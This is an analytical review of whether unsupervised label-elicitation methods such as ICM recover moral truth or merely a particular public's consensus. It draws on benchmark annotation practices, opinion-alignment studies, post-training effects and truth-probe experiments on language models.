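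Some of these gains may have little to do with ICM's search, because examples with random labels produced much of the improvement in Shrivastava and colleagues' tests on other benchmarks. Alizadeh and colleagues didn't report a random-label baseline. They also found that training on ICM's labels worked about as well as training on human labels, but by their description they trained chat models on the human labels and base models on ICM's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

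The result on rights is hard to interpret for a different reason. One claim is that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own. A model that answers "false" may be describing North Korea accurately, but the researchers count the answer as a failure. Failures were much rarer when the claims were worded as rights people "should have", which the researchers take as a sign that the models have learned human aspirations against bias. But a model that always answered "true" would never fail that version, because "true" is the expected answer to every claim in it.

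In the original version, the expected answer is "true" for 31 rights and "false" for seven abuses, such as slavery, regardless of which group the claim mentions. One simple rule therefore determines every answer, and a search for mutually predictable labels has a good chance of finding those answers.

### Who wrote the answer keys

Norm Bank is meant to describe what its participants thought, not to set a standard of right and wrong. It also includes commonsense items from ETHICS, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

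To build ETHICS, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, 2020) had English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain write short scenarios. Other workers then labelled them. For commonsense morality, deontology and justice, the researchers kept an example only if at least four of five workers agreed. They took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong, and kept those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

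In cultural consensus terms, the annotators are the informants, and the filter ensures they share one answer key. ICM's accuracy then measures how well its labels match that key on questions this public finds easy.

The utilitarian examples had a looser filter. Workers ranked experiences from the perspective of "a typical person from the US", and a ranking needed agreement from only a majority of seven workers. The reference labels therefore probably contain more disagreement, which may help explain why accuracy was lower on these examples. The prompt may also have contributed, because it confusingly asks which statement is "more useful" before asking which is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but most of these examples only require judging which experience is nicer. Ability still matters, since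 the largest model did far better than the small ones.

Annotators from another country would mostly have given the same labels. When Hendrycks and colleagues had ten people in India relabel each short commonsense test scenario, the majority answer matched the original label 93.9% of the time. They suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. A method that reproduced the Indian majority's answers would therefore score about 94%, well above the 86% that ICM reached with the smaller Llama, so we can't tell from that score which country's norms the labels follow. Mistral's 96% is slightly higher than the Indian majority's agreement with the original labels, but the two figures come from different samples.

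Changing the annotators doesn't remove the problem. *JETHICS* (2025) introduces a Japanese ethics dataset and warns that a high score on it does not guarantee that a model understands Japanese morality.

### What the filter removes

Suppose that some moral judgements are true and others false, whatever people think. A consensus filter then has the following effects:

| The annotators | The question | A method that finds moral truth | A method that returns the annotators' consensus |
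|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and are right | Stays in | Gains a point | Gains a point |
| Are divided | Drops out | No effect | No effect |
| Agree and are wrong | Stays in with a wrong label | Loses a point | Gains a point |

If the annotators agree and are right on 85 of 100 questions, agree and are wrong on five, and are divided on ten, the filter removes the ten divided questions and leaves a benchmark of 90. The consensus method scores 100% and the truthful one 94%. None of those 90 questions favours the truthful method. Some of the divided questions might have, because a method could have been right where the majority was wrong.

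A useful test would need scenarios that most Americans judge one way and most Indians judge the opposite way. If ICM's labels matched the American answer nearly every time, ICM would be returning one public's consensus. If the labels matched neither group consistently, that explanation would look weaker, but they could still follow the majority view in the corpus.

A harder test would be to run ICM on a model trained only on text from before 1931, using claims about practices that were widely accepted then and are widely condemned now. For example, many American school boards in the 1920s dismissed female teachers who married. If ICM labelled most of these practices as unacceptable, the period's consensus could not explain the result. The labels might still reflect the views of the period's reformers, and the test assumes that today's judgements are better.

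Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 Reddit scenarios on which voters were almost evenly split. These have no answer key, but they could show whether a method becomes less confident when people disagree. The models of 2020 were poor at this. The best of three, fine-tuned on ETHICS, could tell a controversial scenario from a clear one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Whose opinions base models give

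If accuracy on ETHICS can't identify the public behind the labels, opinion surveys might, because they include questions on which groups disagree. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with 60 American demographic groups on 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls, a dataset they call OpinionQA. They gave the models no instruction to speak for any group. For each model and group, they calculated

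alignment = average over all questions of 1 − W/(N − 1),

where N is the number of answer options and W is the Wasserstein distance. To find W, multiply each bit of probability that must move to turn one set of answers into the other by the number of places it moves, and add up the products for the cheapest way of doing this. A score of 1 means that the model's probabilities match the group's answers exactly.

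The base models most resembled people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback most resembled people who were liberal, wealthy and well educated. The table compares one model of each kind:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | .772 | .661 |
| Moderate | .792 | .705 |
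| Liberal | .774 | .721 |
| Income under $30,000 | .801 | .692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | .777 | .708 |

The differences between groups are small, and the base model's higher scores don't necessarily mean that it had human-like opinions. If a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered options, a model that gives each option a probability of 25% scores .83, while a model that puts all its probability on the group's most common answer scores only .67. A model with no opinions can therefore look quite representative, and it will look most like the group whose answers are most evenly spread.

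*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models often favour an option because of its position, such as the one labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over every possible order of the options, base models' answers were close to uniform.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by letting models answer in their own words. It put three base models and their post-trained versions through simulated interviews on 59 economic questions, then used another model to sort the replies into the survey's categories. The base models' replies were closer to the human distribution than the post-trained models' replies in every comparison. They were also closer than a uniform spread of answers in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by a stricter measure that ignores the order of the options. Base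 models therefore seem to have learned something about the range of human opinion, at least on American economic questions.

The models' political lean seems to follow their training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the text used to train three families of open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every pretraining dataset, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. They also compared the positions in the text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found a correlation of .88. The link was already present in most of the base models. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't establish the cause, but the result is what we would expect if base models gave something like the corpus majority view.

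That view need not be the view of any country's people. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, studied 32 US Supreme Court cases and found that models' answers followed the leanings of pretraining text but did not correlate strongly with the views of surveyed Americans. However, all eight models were post-trained, and only two had been trained on exactly the text the researchers examined.

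ICM's success on ETHICS is less surprising given that the annotators were English speakers from three rich countries, and people like them wrote much of the English text these base models were trained on.

### What post-training changes

Most studies of models' default opinions concern post-trained models, so they provide only indirect evidence about ICM. In the best known, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in two international surveys and put the questions to one of Anthropic's chat models. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. When the questions were asked in Russian, its answers were still not closest to those of people in Russia.

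The model was also much more certain than people. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, but they didn't report results for a base model.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese models also lean towards American values, and that using Chinese prompts reduced this lean only slightly. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven families of models before and after post-training. In six of them, post-training widened the differences in how favourably the model treated different countries. For Qwen, the difference grew from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. Pretraining may therefore account for the general lean towards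 American values, while post-training adds preferences for particular countries.

There is a mathematical reason to expect post-training to exaggerate small differences. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, start from the standard result that an ideally trained model's probabilities satisfy

p(answer) ∝ p_base(answer) × exp(β × reward),

where β is larger when training lets the model move further from the base model. Suppose that two answers start out equally likely and that the reward for one is higher by .1, perhaps because slightly more annotators preferred it. With β at 10, the odds in its favour become 2.7 to 1. With β at 50, they become 148 to 1.

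Experiments show similar amplification. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on mixtures of two groups' majority answers, such as those of Democrats and Republicans. On questions covered in training, the models' direct answers favoured the more common group more strongly than the mixture did. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect.

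Much of the narrowing can happen in the first stage of post-training, when the model is trained on example responses. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) asked models to answer as particular people from 12 countries. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model's answers were 1.22 times as spread out as the real people's answers. After the first stage of post-training, they were only 0.59 times as spread out.

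ICM avoids post-training by human raters, but it can still narrow opinion because it returns one label per question, however divided the base model was. In the political experiment by Canavan and colleagues, a similar method called bootstrapping labelled every liberal answer correct. If the same happened with contested moral questions, the labels would look like the settled morality of one public, even though the base model had learned the moralities of several. Pothugunta and Lalor found a comparable excess of agreement on corruption and religion among mostly post-trained models. Mahbub and colleagues have used ICM to produce separate labels for different groups, which at least makes the choice of public explicit.

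### Agreement as moral evidence

A defender of Alizadeh and colleagues could reply that wide agreement among careful judges is some evidence of moral truth. We accept expert agreement as evidence in other subjects, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that established ethical theories draw on centuries of experience from many cultures. In consensus theory, if even a few competent judges independently agree, their answer is very likely to be correct. On this view, a method that matches the consensus of careful judges has probably found the truth.

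The weak point is the assumption that the judges are competent. Romney and colleagues could check their students' answers to general-knowledge questions against the correct ones, but nobody can check moral competence this way. In a society that accepted slavery, agreement would have produced equally high odds in favour of slavery. The judges aren't independent either, because people learn much of their morality from parents, teachers and religious leaders, who may have learned it from a few common sources.

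Agreement between cultures with different traditions and interests is better evidence than agreement within one culture, so the match between American and Indian annotators provides some evidence. But the match covers only questions that the original annotators found easy, which are the ones people least need a model's help with.

One could avoid the objection by holding that a society's agreement makes an act right, a position *JETHICS* mentions. The consensus key would then be correct by definition for that society. But each society would have its own correct key, and a researcher would still have to find out whose key the method had returned.

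Moral reformers often try to improve on common opinion by arguing that a practice conflicts with other things people believe, but coherence in the sense of mutual predictability doesn't expose such conflicts. Hendrycks and colleagues note that commonsense moral principles can be inconsistent even within one culture at one time. If most writers condemn cruelty to dogs and accept similar treatment of pigs, each judgement helps to predict the other, so mutual predictability would not lead ICM to change either.

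## Naming the group: recovering the views of a chosen public

The moral benchmarks did not specify whose judgements ICM should reproduce. Mahbub and colleagues named a group in each prompt, such as Republicans or people from Brazil, and ran ICM separately for each group. ICM recovered many of each group's answers without labels, which suggests that base models have learned how several different groups answer. But answers that match a group's survey responses could also come from a stereotype that happens to be accurate.

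### How the claims and labels work

For the two survey benchmarks, Mahbub and colleagues turn the possible answers to a question into claims. For a question about whether women should have equal rights with men, one claim is that the majority of people from Brazil would answer "Should". The base model then labels each claim true or false.

Claims about the same question are logically linked, because two different answers can't both be the majority's. To keep these links clear, Mahbub and colleagues used only questions with two or three options and dropped those with five-point scales. A related George Washington University thesis, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), describes the search as making the labels for related claims more coherent while keeping them in line with the model's scores. The links follow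 from the answer options, so they shouldn't reveal the reference labels, unlike the rule for TruthfulQA, which did.

The base model labels the claims, and the researchers put these labelled examples in a prompt with a description of the group and a new question. The chat version of the same model then answers the question on the group's behalf.

### Results on four benchmarks

The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The last three columns show how well the chat model did with no examples, with examples labelled by ICM, and with the same examples labelled correctly.

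| Benchmark | Task | Groups | Zero-shot | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Predict the most common survey answer | 13 countries | 63.9% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Predict the most common survey answer | Democrats, Republicans, Independents | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Choose the response a user would prefer | Four types of user, such as "direct, concise, fact-first" | about 74% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
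| OvertonBench | Write an answer to a political question | Democrats, Republicans, Independents | 3.79 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Another language model scored the OvertonBench answers from 0 to 5 for how well they represented the group. The zero-shot figures for the last two benchmarks are simple averages over the groups.

ICM's labels worked about as well as correct ones on the first three benchmarks and slightly less well on the fourth. With random labels, accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA was only 61.4%, so the content of the labels mattered here. Random labels had helped much more in Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, probably because those tests used base models, which needed examples to identify the task.

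The five smaller models that Mahbub and colleagues tested did less well, recovering roughly half to two-thirds of the gain from correct labels on GlobalOpinionQA. The weakest, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four benchmarks.

### Equally accurate labels, different results

ICM's labels on GlobalOpinionQA were as useful as reference labels, even though their accuracy ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. To find out why, Mahbub and colleagues randomly changed some of the labels for each group, correcting some and making others wrong, until the new set was less coherent than the old one but as accurate to within half a percentage point.

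The original labels did better on all four benchmarks, and in 23 of 24 comparisons across the six models. On OpinionQA the difference was about eight points. The paper also reports a difference of about eight points on GlobalOpinionQA, and concludes that accurate but incoherent labels carry almost no usable information. However, in its detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA, the scrambled labels scored 67.0%, less than five points below ICM and three above zero-shot prompting.

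It is surprising that coherent errors do less damage than random ones. Suppose Brazil's real answers and a caricature of them agree on 16 of 20 questions. A set of labels that matches the caricature on every question is 80% accurate, as is a set that matches the real answers except for four random errors. An ideal reader would recognise the caricature in the first set and the real answers in the second, so would do better with the second.

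The models may have done the opposite because they had no fully correct picture of Brazil. On this view, the examples mainly determine which of its existing pictures the chat model uses, and ICM's labels fit that picture closely because a model with the same pretraining produced them. Correct labels would lead the model to use the same picture, which would explain why they were no better. A coherent set of labels would then lead the chat model to adopt a whole outlook, including its errors, and to make related errors on new questions.

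A less interesting possibility is that scrambling broke the logical links between labels. A prompt stating that most Republicans consider men and women similar as parents, and also that most consider them different, would confuse any reader. Mahbub and colleagues did find that the chat model answered more consistently when its examples were labelled by ICM than when they had reference labels. When asked about two opposite answers separately, it more often accepted exactly one.

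### Groups the model knows less well

Accuracy improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. It also improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. Independents may have little in common beyond not identifying with either party, in which case there is no strong consensus to find.

Mahbub and colleagues suggest that ICM works less well for groups that are rare in the training text. That is plausible for Nigeria, but Britain also had one of the three lowest scores, and English-language training text presumably contains a great deal about Britain. The explanation remains a guess without a count of the relevant text.

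They then tested whether a few human answers could help the three lowest-scoring countries. After running ICM, they found the question whose label was least predictable from the others, fixed its label to the real survey answer, and ran the search again. They did this once in each of four data splits, so each country received four answers. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing the questions.

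| Questions chosen for human answers | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those where ICM was least certain | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| Those where the chat model was least certain | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| Random questions | 61% | 54% | 42% |

Mahbub and colleagues report that accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, which is a lot for so few answers.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model has two pictures of Nigerian opinion and gives the wrong one a probability of .6. Each picture predicts its own answer with probability .9. On a question where the pictures disagree, the model gives the wrong picture's answer a probability of .6 × .9 + .4 × .1 = .58, so it is uncertain. If a human supplies the other answer, the odds shift from 3:2 against the right picture to 6:1 in its favour. On a question where the pictures agree, the model is already 90%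 confident, and a human answer doesn't help distinguish them.

In all three countries, the labels became less coherent as accuracy on new questions rose. Some loss of coherence is normal, since fixing a label restricts the search. But ICM's original labels were more coherent and less accurate about the country, so the most coherent set of labels for a named public can be wrong about that public.

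The experiment covered only three countries, chosen for their low scores, and used a single random seed. Low scores often improve on a second attempt, although random questions barely raised Nigeria's score. The other ten countries showed no significant change. The thesis also makes only cautious claims about human corrections, which were tested on a different part of the data from the main results.

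Other work also suggests that real answers help most for groups a model represents poorly. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) described simulated people by values taken from real survey responses, which reduced prediction errors most for underrepresented populations.

### Several answer keys or one well-informed author

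If ICM returns different keys for different groups, the model must have learned more than one, and a prompt that names no group still has to lead to one of them. There is good evidence that such a prompt isn't neutral. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 models to rate the offensiveness, politeness or intimacy of short texts and compared the ratings with those of different demographic groups. With no group named, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated people. Base models were usually closest to the oldest group and most post-trained models to the youngest, so post-training seems to change the default.

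Showing that the keys for named groups differ is harder. ICM's labels on OpinionQA were 89% accurate for Democrats and 90% for Republicans. If the two parties' majorities agreed on 80% of the claims, a single key could be 90% accurate for both by matching them on all of those claims and matching each party on half of the rest. A researcher would need to report accuracy separately for the claims on which the parties disagree.

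OvertonBench provides better evidence. With zero-shot prompting, the chat model scored 4.75 when writing for Democrats and 2.80 when writing for Republicans. ICM's examples raised the Republican score to 3.88 and the Democratic score only to 4.80. The examples evidently gave the model information about Republicans that the party's name alone had not.

Different keys could still come from the same consensus cluster. "The majority of people from Brazil would answer 'Should'" is a claim about Brazilians, and a Brazilian, a Jordanian and an American pollster could all agree on it. One well-informed author could label the claims for all 13 countries. The keys might therefore reflect what Brazilians and Jordanians write, or what the wider world writes about them.

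### Stereotypes as a rival explanation

Outsiders may have written much of the text that mentions a group by name. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four chat models with 3,200 people. Some people answered as members of a group, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. When models played a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision, their answers to questions about immigration and life in America were often closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers. One model, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of the border. These models date from 2023, but newer ones also learn from text written by outsiders.

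Outsiders can be systematically wrong. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) describes survey research that found American partisans overestimate the other party's willingness to subvert democracy.

ICM's scores on the survey benchmarks can't rule out exaggeration of this kind, because they count only whether a label matches the most common answer. If 55% of Republicans choose an answer and the model believes that 95% do, the label is still correct. Many stereotypes exaggerate a real difference, which Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, call a kernel of truth. They measure the exaggeration with

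predicted Republican average = R + γ(R − D),

where R and D are the real averages for Republicans and Democrats, and γ is zero for an accurate prediction. On ten political questions, γ averaged .44 for human guessers and between .59 and 1.66 for six language models. If the real averages were 4.5 and 3.5 on a seven-point scale, the human guess would be about 4.9 and the most exaggerated model's about 6.2. The values varied widely between questions, so the averages are only a rough guide.

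*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found larger distortions in four newer chat models. Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Even a good forecaster would produce some of this distortion by giving only the most likely answer. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group would say "yes". Group membership explains 1% of the variation in their answers. If a forecaster predicts "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second, group membership explains all of the variation in the predictions. ICM's labels have the same effect because they record only each group's majority answer. Giving only the most likely answer can't be the whole explanation for the chat models, since they still exaggerated when they gave a probability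 for every option.

Base models may be less prone to caricaturing groups than post-trained models. In simulated economic interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues, differences between groups were about 70% of their real size for base models and about twice their real size for post-trained models. The base models also better reproduced which groups were similar to one another. Since ICM takes its labels from a base model, the labels may be more likely to understate differences between groups than to exaggerate them, although a chat model then uses those labels to answer.

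Occhipinti and colleagues found that naming a group brought 10 of 11 base models closer to that group's ratings, but only 5 of 12 post-trained models. The table shows how much higher Black people's ratings were than White people's on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the study's average results. For models, it shows the difference between the ratings they gave when told to answer as a Black person and as a White person.

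| Rating | People | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +.070 | +.075 | +.106 |
| Intimacy | +.043 | +.019 | +.047 |
| Politeness | +.029 | −.032 | −.048 |

On offensiveness, the base models came close to the real difference, and the post-trained models exaggerated it by about half. On politeness, both reversed the difference. Occhipinti and colleagues found that naming almost any group raised the politeness ratings, which had been too low. A model can therefore move closer to a group's answers without having learned what distinguishes that group.

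A model can exaggerate a group's views and still describe them more accurately than outsiders do. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked Republicans how much they cared about the environment when buying things. They averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale. GPT-4o, told to answer as a typical Republican, averaged 3.08. Democrats' guesses were much further off and put the average Republican on the side opposed to green products, so the model can't simply have been repeating what Democrats believe about Republicans.

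Questions like these would be a good test for ICM, because the stereotypical answer is the opposite of the group's real majority answer. If ICM usually returned the real answer, its success would be hard to attribute to stereotypes. GPT-4o would have passed narrowly on this subject, since the midpoint of the scale is 3.

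## Whether models represent what is believed apart from what is true

A model could represent whether people believe a claim separately from whether the claim is true, in which case a method could in principle read only whether it is true. Most of the evidence comes from probes trained with correct labels, mostly on chat models. These probes can show that a model contains the information, but not that a label-free method would find it in a base model or select it over another coherent set of answers.

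### Statements that an era believed

In Darwin's time, physicists thought light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. A model trained on modern text has presumably learned both that people believed this and that it is false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether one direction in the model's activations carries both facts.

The researchers chose ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind. The last column gives the average score from a truth probe, which the researchers had trained on 800 true and 800 false statements of ordinary fact.

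| Kind of statement | True today? | Accepted at the time? | Truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | +0.41 |
| Era-believed | No | Yes | −1.10 |
| Era-false | No | No | −0.97 |

The era-believed statements scored slightly lower on the truth probe than the era-false ones. They should have scored higher if the probe responded to whether people had once believed a statement.

A second probe, trained to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones, was 95.2% accurate, so the activations do contain some information about what each era believed. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was −0.003. This is closer to zero than the roughly 0.023 reported for two random directions.

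The right angle is weaker evidence for separation than it looks, because two probes whose directions are at right angles can still give almost the same answers. This happens when each probe reads a different activation and the two activations nearly always rise and fall together. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the measure that accounts for such correlations, and it predicted almost perfectly how well a truth probe from one domain would work in another. The average scores in the table are better evidence for separation because they avoid this problem.

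The second probe may also have picked up something other than belief. The prompt for era-believed statements asked for misconceptions and superseded theories, while the prompt for era-false statements also asked for fabricated historical events. Although the researchers meant the two sets to cover the same topics, a probe could classify many statements correctly by distinguishing theories from invented events.

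They also warn that truth probes may track how coherent or how likely a statement is, and that a probe trained on plain facts may measure something different when applied to plausible falsehoods. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes a related criticism, that such probes might detect how common a belief is among people.

The experiment can't rule that out for beliefs that people hold today. Modern text treats the aether as a discarded theory, so the facts, the majority view in the corpus and the view of encyclopedia writers all agree, and only the Victorian view differs. The low scores therefore separate present-day knowledge from past belief, but they provide no evidence about mistakes that most modern writers share.

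### When the model plays the character

The researchers also had the models play these characters, to see whether the truth scores would change accordingly. They mainly used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.3 and repeated the central tests on Qwen3 8B. The table gives results for Llama, with truth scores scaled so that 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for ordinary true ones. To test whether a model would maintain a false claim, they replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

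| Training | False claims tested | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | Era-believed | .05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training, which also teaches the character's outlook | Era-believed | .12 | 62% |
| Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly malicious | For example, denials of historical atrocities | .28 | 56% |

Fine-tuning on in-character answers produced a convincing Darwin, but the truth scores of his false beliefs barely rose, and the model usually abandoned them when challenged. The same kind of model defended era-true statements 65% of the time, so it wasn't giving way to every objection. The two deeper kinds of training did move the truth scores. After Open Character Training, Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often.

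Even light role-play made the truth probe reflect a little of what a character would have accepted. When a prompt told Llama to be one of the characters, scores fell further for era-false statements than for era-believed ones, by .86 on the probe's raw scale, and this happened for all 15 characters. Some of this effect was not specific to the character. When the prompt included biographical facts, facts about the other characters produced about three-quarters of the effect (.67 against .88). Those two figures are shaky because they come from a layer where the probe failed to separate true from false statements in chat-formatted text.

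These results seem to conflict with two earlier ones. Lampinen and colleagues found that a long scripted conversation could reverse a truth probe's readings, and Kozlowski and colleagues found that a probe's classifications of contested political claims changed with the character's party. The results may differ because the errors of the 1880s have well-known corrections, while the political claims still have defenders and the claims about the conversation had no established answer outside it. Nobody has tested all three kinds of claim with the same probe and model.

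### Quirky models and characters in stories

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues also tested probes trained with correct labels. They fine-tuned eight base models on 12 tasks each to make 96 "quirky" models, which answered correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. They then trained the probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's.

The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference between Bob's answers and the correct ones. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it still recovered 75%, while CCS recovered only 54% in the same test. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes gave Bob's.

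CCS was also sensitive to wording. On one model, Mistral 7B, its score in the easy-to-hard test fell from .67 to −.01 when the researchers varied the phrasing of the questions, while the best labelled probe fell only from .87 to .83.

One of the 12 tasks resembles a real misconception. Bob thinks a city is a capital if it is the largest in its region, a mistake people make about Philadelphia. This task was uninformative because the models had trouble learning Bob's errors. As a result, probes trained on his answers did nearly as well as probes trained on the correct ones (.89 against .93), which left almost no gap to recover. The other mistakes were mostly artificial, such as judging whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere by its longitude. The models had also learned many of the right answers in pretraining, before anyone taught them Bob's errors. If a misconception were already in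 the pretraining text, a model might never have learned the right answer, and a probe could not recover it.

Models can also track what a character in a story believes. In a typical test, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) fitted probes to two 7-billion-parameter models reading such stories. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes could separately decode what the character believed and what an all-knowing reader would know. The information about the reader's knowledge was generally stronger.

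Here the story supplies both the belief and the fact. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found a similar distinction in what models write. Models confirmed fairly often that James believes something false, but they tended to correct a user who said "I believe" the same thing. People who repeat a popular myth usually state it as a fact, so it often appears in training text without "James believes" or "I believe" in front of it.

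### Truth directions that do not transfer

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* challenges the idea that a researcher could find a single truth direction and use it everywhere. It tested common truth probes on 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The probes did moderately well on new statements of the kind they were trained on, but noticeably worse on the other kinds.

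Truth and falsehood were not exact opposites either. The researchers trained one probe to pick out true statements and another to pick out false ones, then measured how many independent directions the two probes spanned. A single true-false scale would give 1, and the best probes gave 1.93. This result conflicts with the CCS loss, which treats truth and falsehood as opposites.

They also found a third signal for statements whose truth or falsity the model could not have learned in training, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes often classified these as true or false with high confidence. But every one of these statements contained invented names, so the signal might only reflect unfamiliar words. The researchers want to see it tested on more natural examples.

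Their criticism of labels is the most relevant to elicitation. A probe's labels record what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. If the city of Bissau never appeared in a model's training data, labelling "Bissau is in Congo" as false trains the probe on the labeller's knowledge rather than the model's.

Some of the poor transfer may be due to the models' small size. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any topic with Llama 2 7B, but beat chance on all six with the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. Beating chance is a low bar, but the result suggests that larger models have a more consistent truth direction. When the researchers replaced the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model with random ones, the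 probes fell from perfect scores to near chance, so they had been detecting something the model learned in training.

Some difficulties remain in larger models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) finds that truth directions vary between layers and between factual and reasoning tasks, and that simply instructing the model to judge correctness changes them.

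Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. Their probes transferred poorly between many pairs of domains, but a probe trained on all the domains worked well across them. They conclude that models contain both general and narrow truth directions. A researcher with labels from many subjects could therefore look for a general direction. But the researcher would find it hard to check whether that direction still tracks the truth in a subject where the experts are wrong, because the labels for that subject would be wrong too.

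### Why a truth direction might follow the text

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes how a truth direction could form. The researchers trained very small networks on sequences containing two subjects, each followed by an answer, such as "the capital city of France" followed by "Paris". In most sequences both answers were correct, and in the rest both were random. "Correct" meant only that the answer frequently followed that subject.

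The networks first memorised the usual answer for each subject. Later, they began to compare the answer in the text with the memorised one, and a mismatch shifted the activations in a consistent direction. This helped them predict the second answer, because a wrong first answer meant the second would be random too. The resulting direction separated true statements from false ones, but it measured only agreement with the answers most common in the training data.

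On this account, a model that had memorised "no nails" from the 700 pages about the invented bridge would register "the bridge contains nails" as a mismatch. The toy networks are far simpler than a real model, which could learn that some sources are more reliable than others. A better test would change the text a large model is trained on and check whether its truth direction changes to match.

### Four invented worlds

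Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Social Priors*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads. Each set contained 12,358 documents about the same people using AI assistants for the same tasks. The sets differed only in the motive they attributed to most users: helping others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, getting the task done, or exploiting people.

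Before the fine-tuning, the researchers fitted a truth probe to the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish-English translations. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned copies. In each copy, the probe placed claims from that copy's own world further towards "true" than claims from the other three worlds. It still ranked ordinary true statements above false ones at least 94% of the time in every model, so a broken probe does not explain the result.

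Familiar wording could also explain this result, since each copy had just been trained on thousands of documents that made similar claims. The researchers tested this by negating the claims, because a probe that responded only to familiar words would still give the negated versions high scores. Instead, negation lowered the scores of claims from a model's own world relative to those from the other worlds in all 12 cases (four worlds with three training runs each). The pattern also held for nine separate facts about each world. Familiar wording is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the negated claims were also less probable as text, so the probe could still be tracking likelihood.

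The truth direction therefore seems to follow what the training text asserts. But the result is only a comparison between worlds, and a claim can score higher than its rivals without scoring as high as an established fact. The claims were also easy to change, because the original model's training text probably contained little that settled what most users of AI want.

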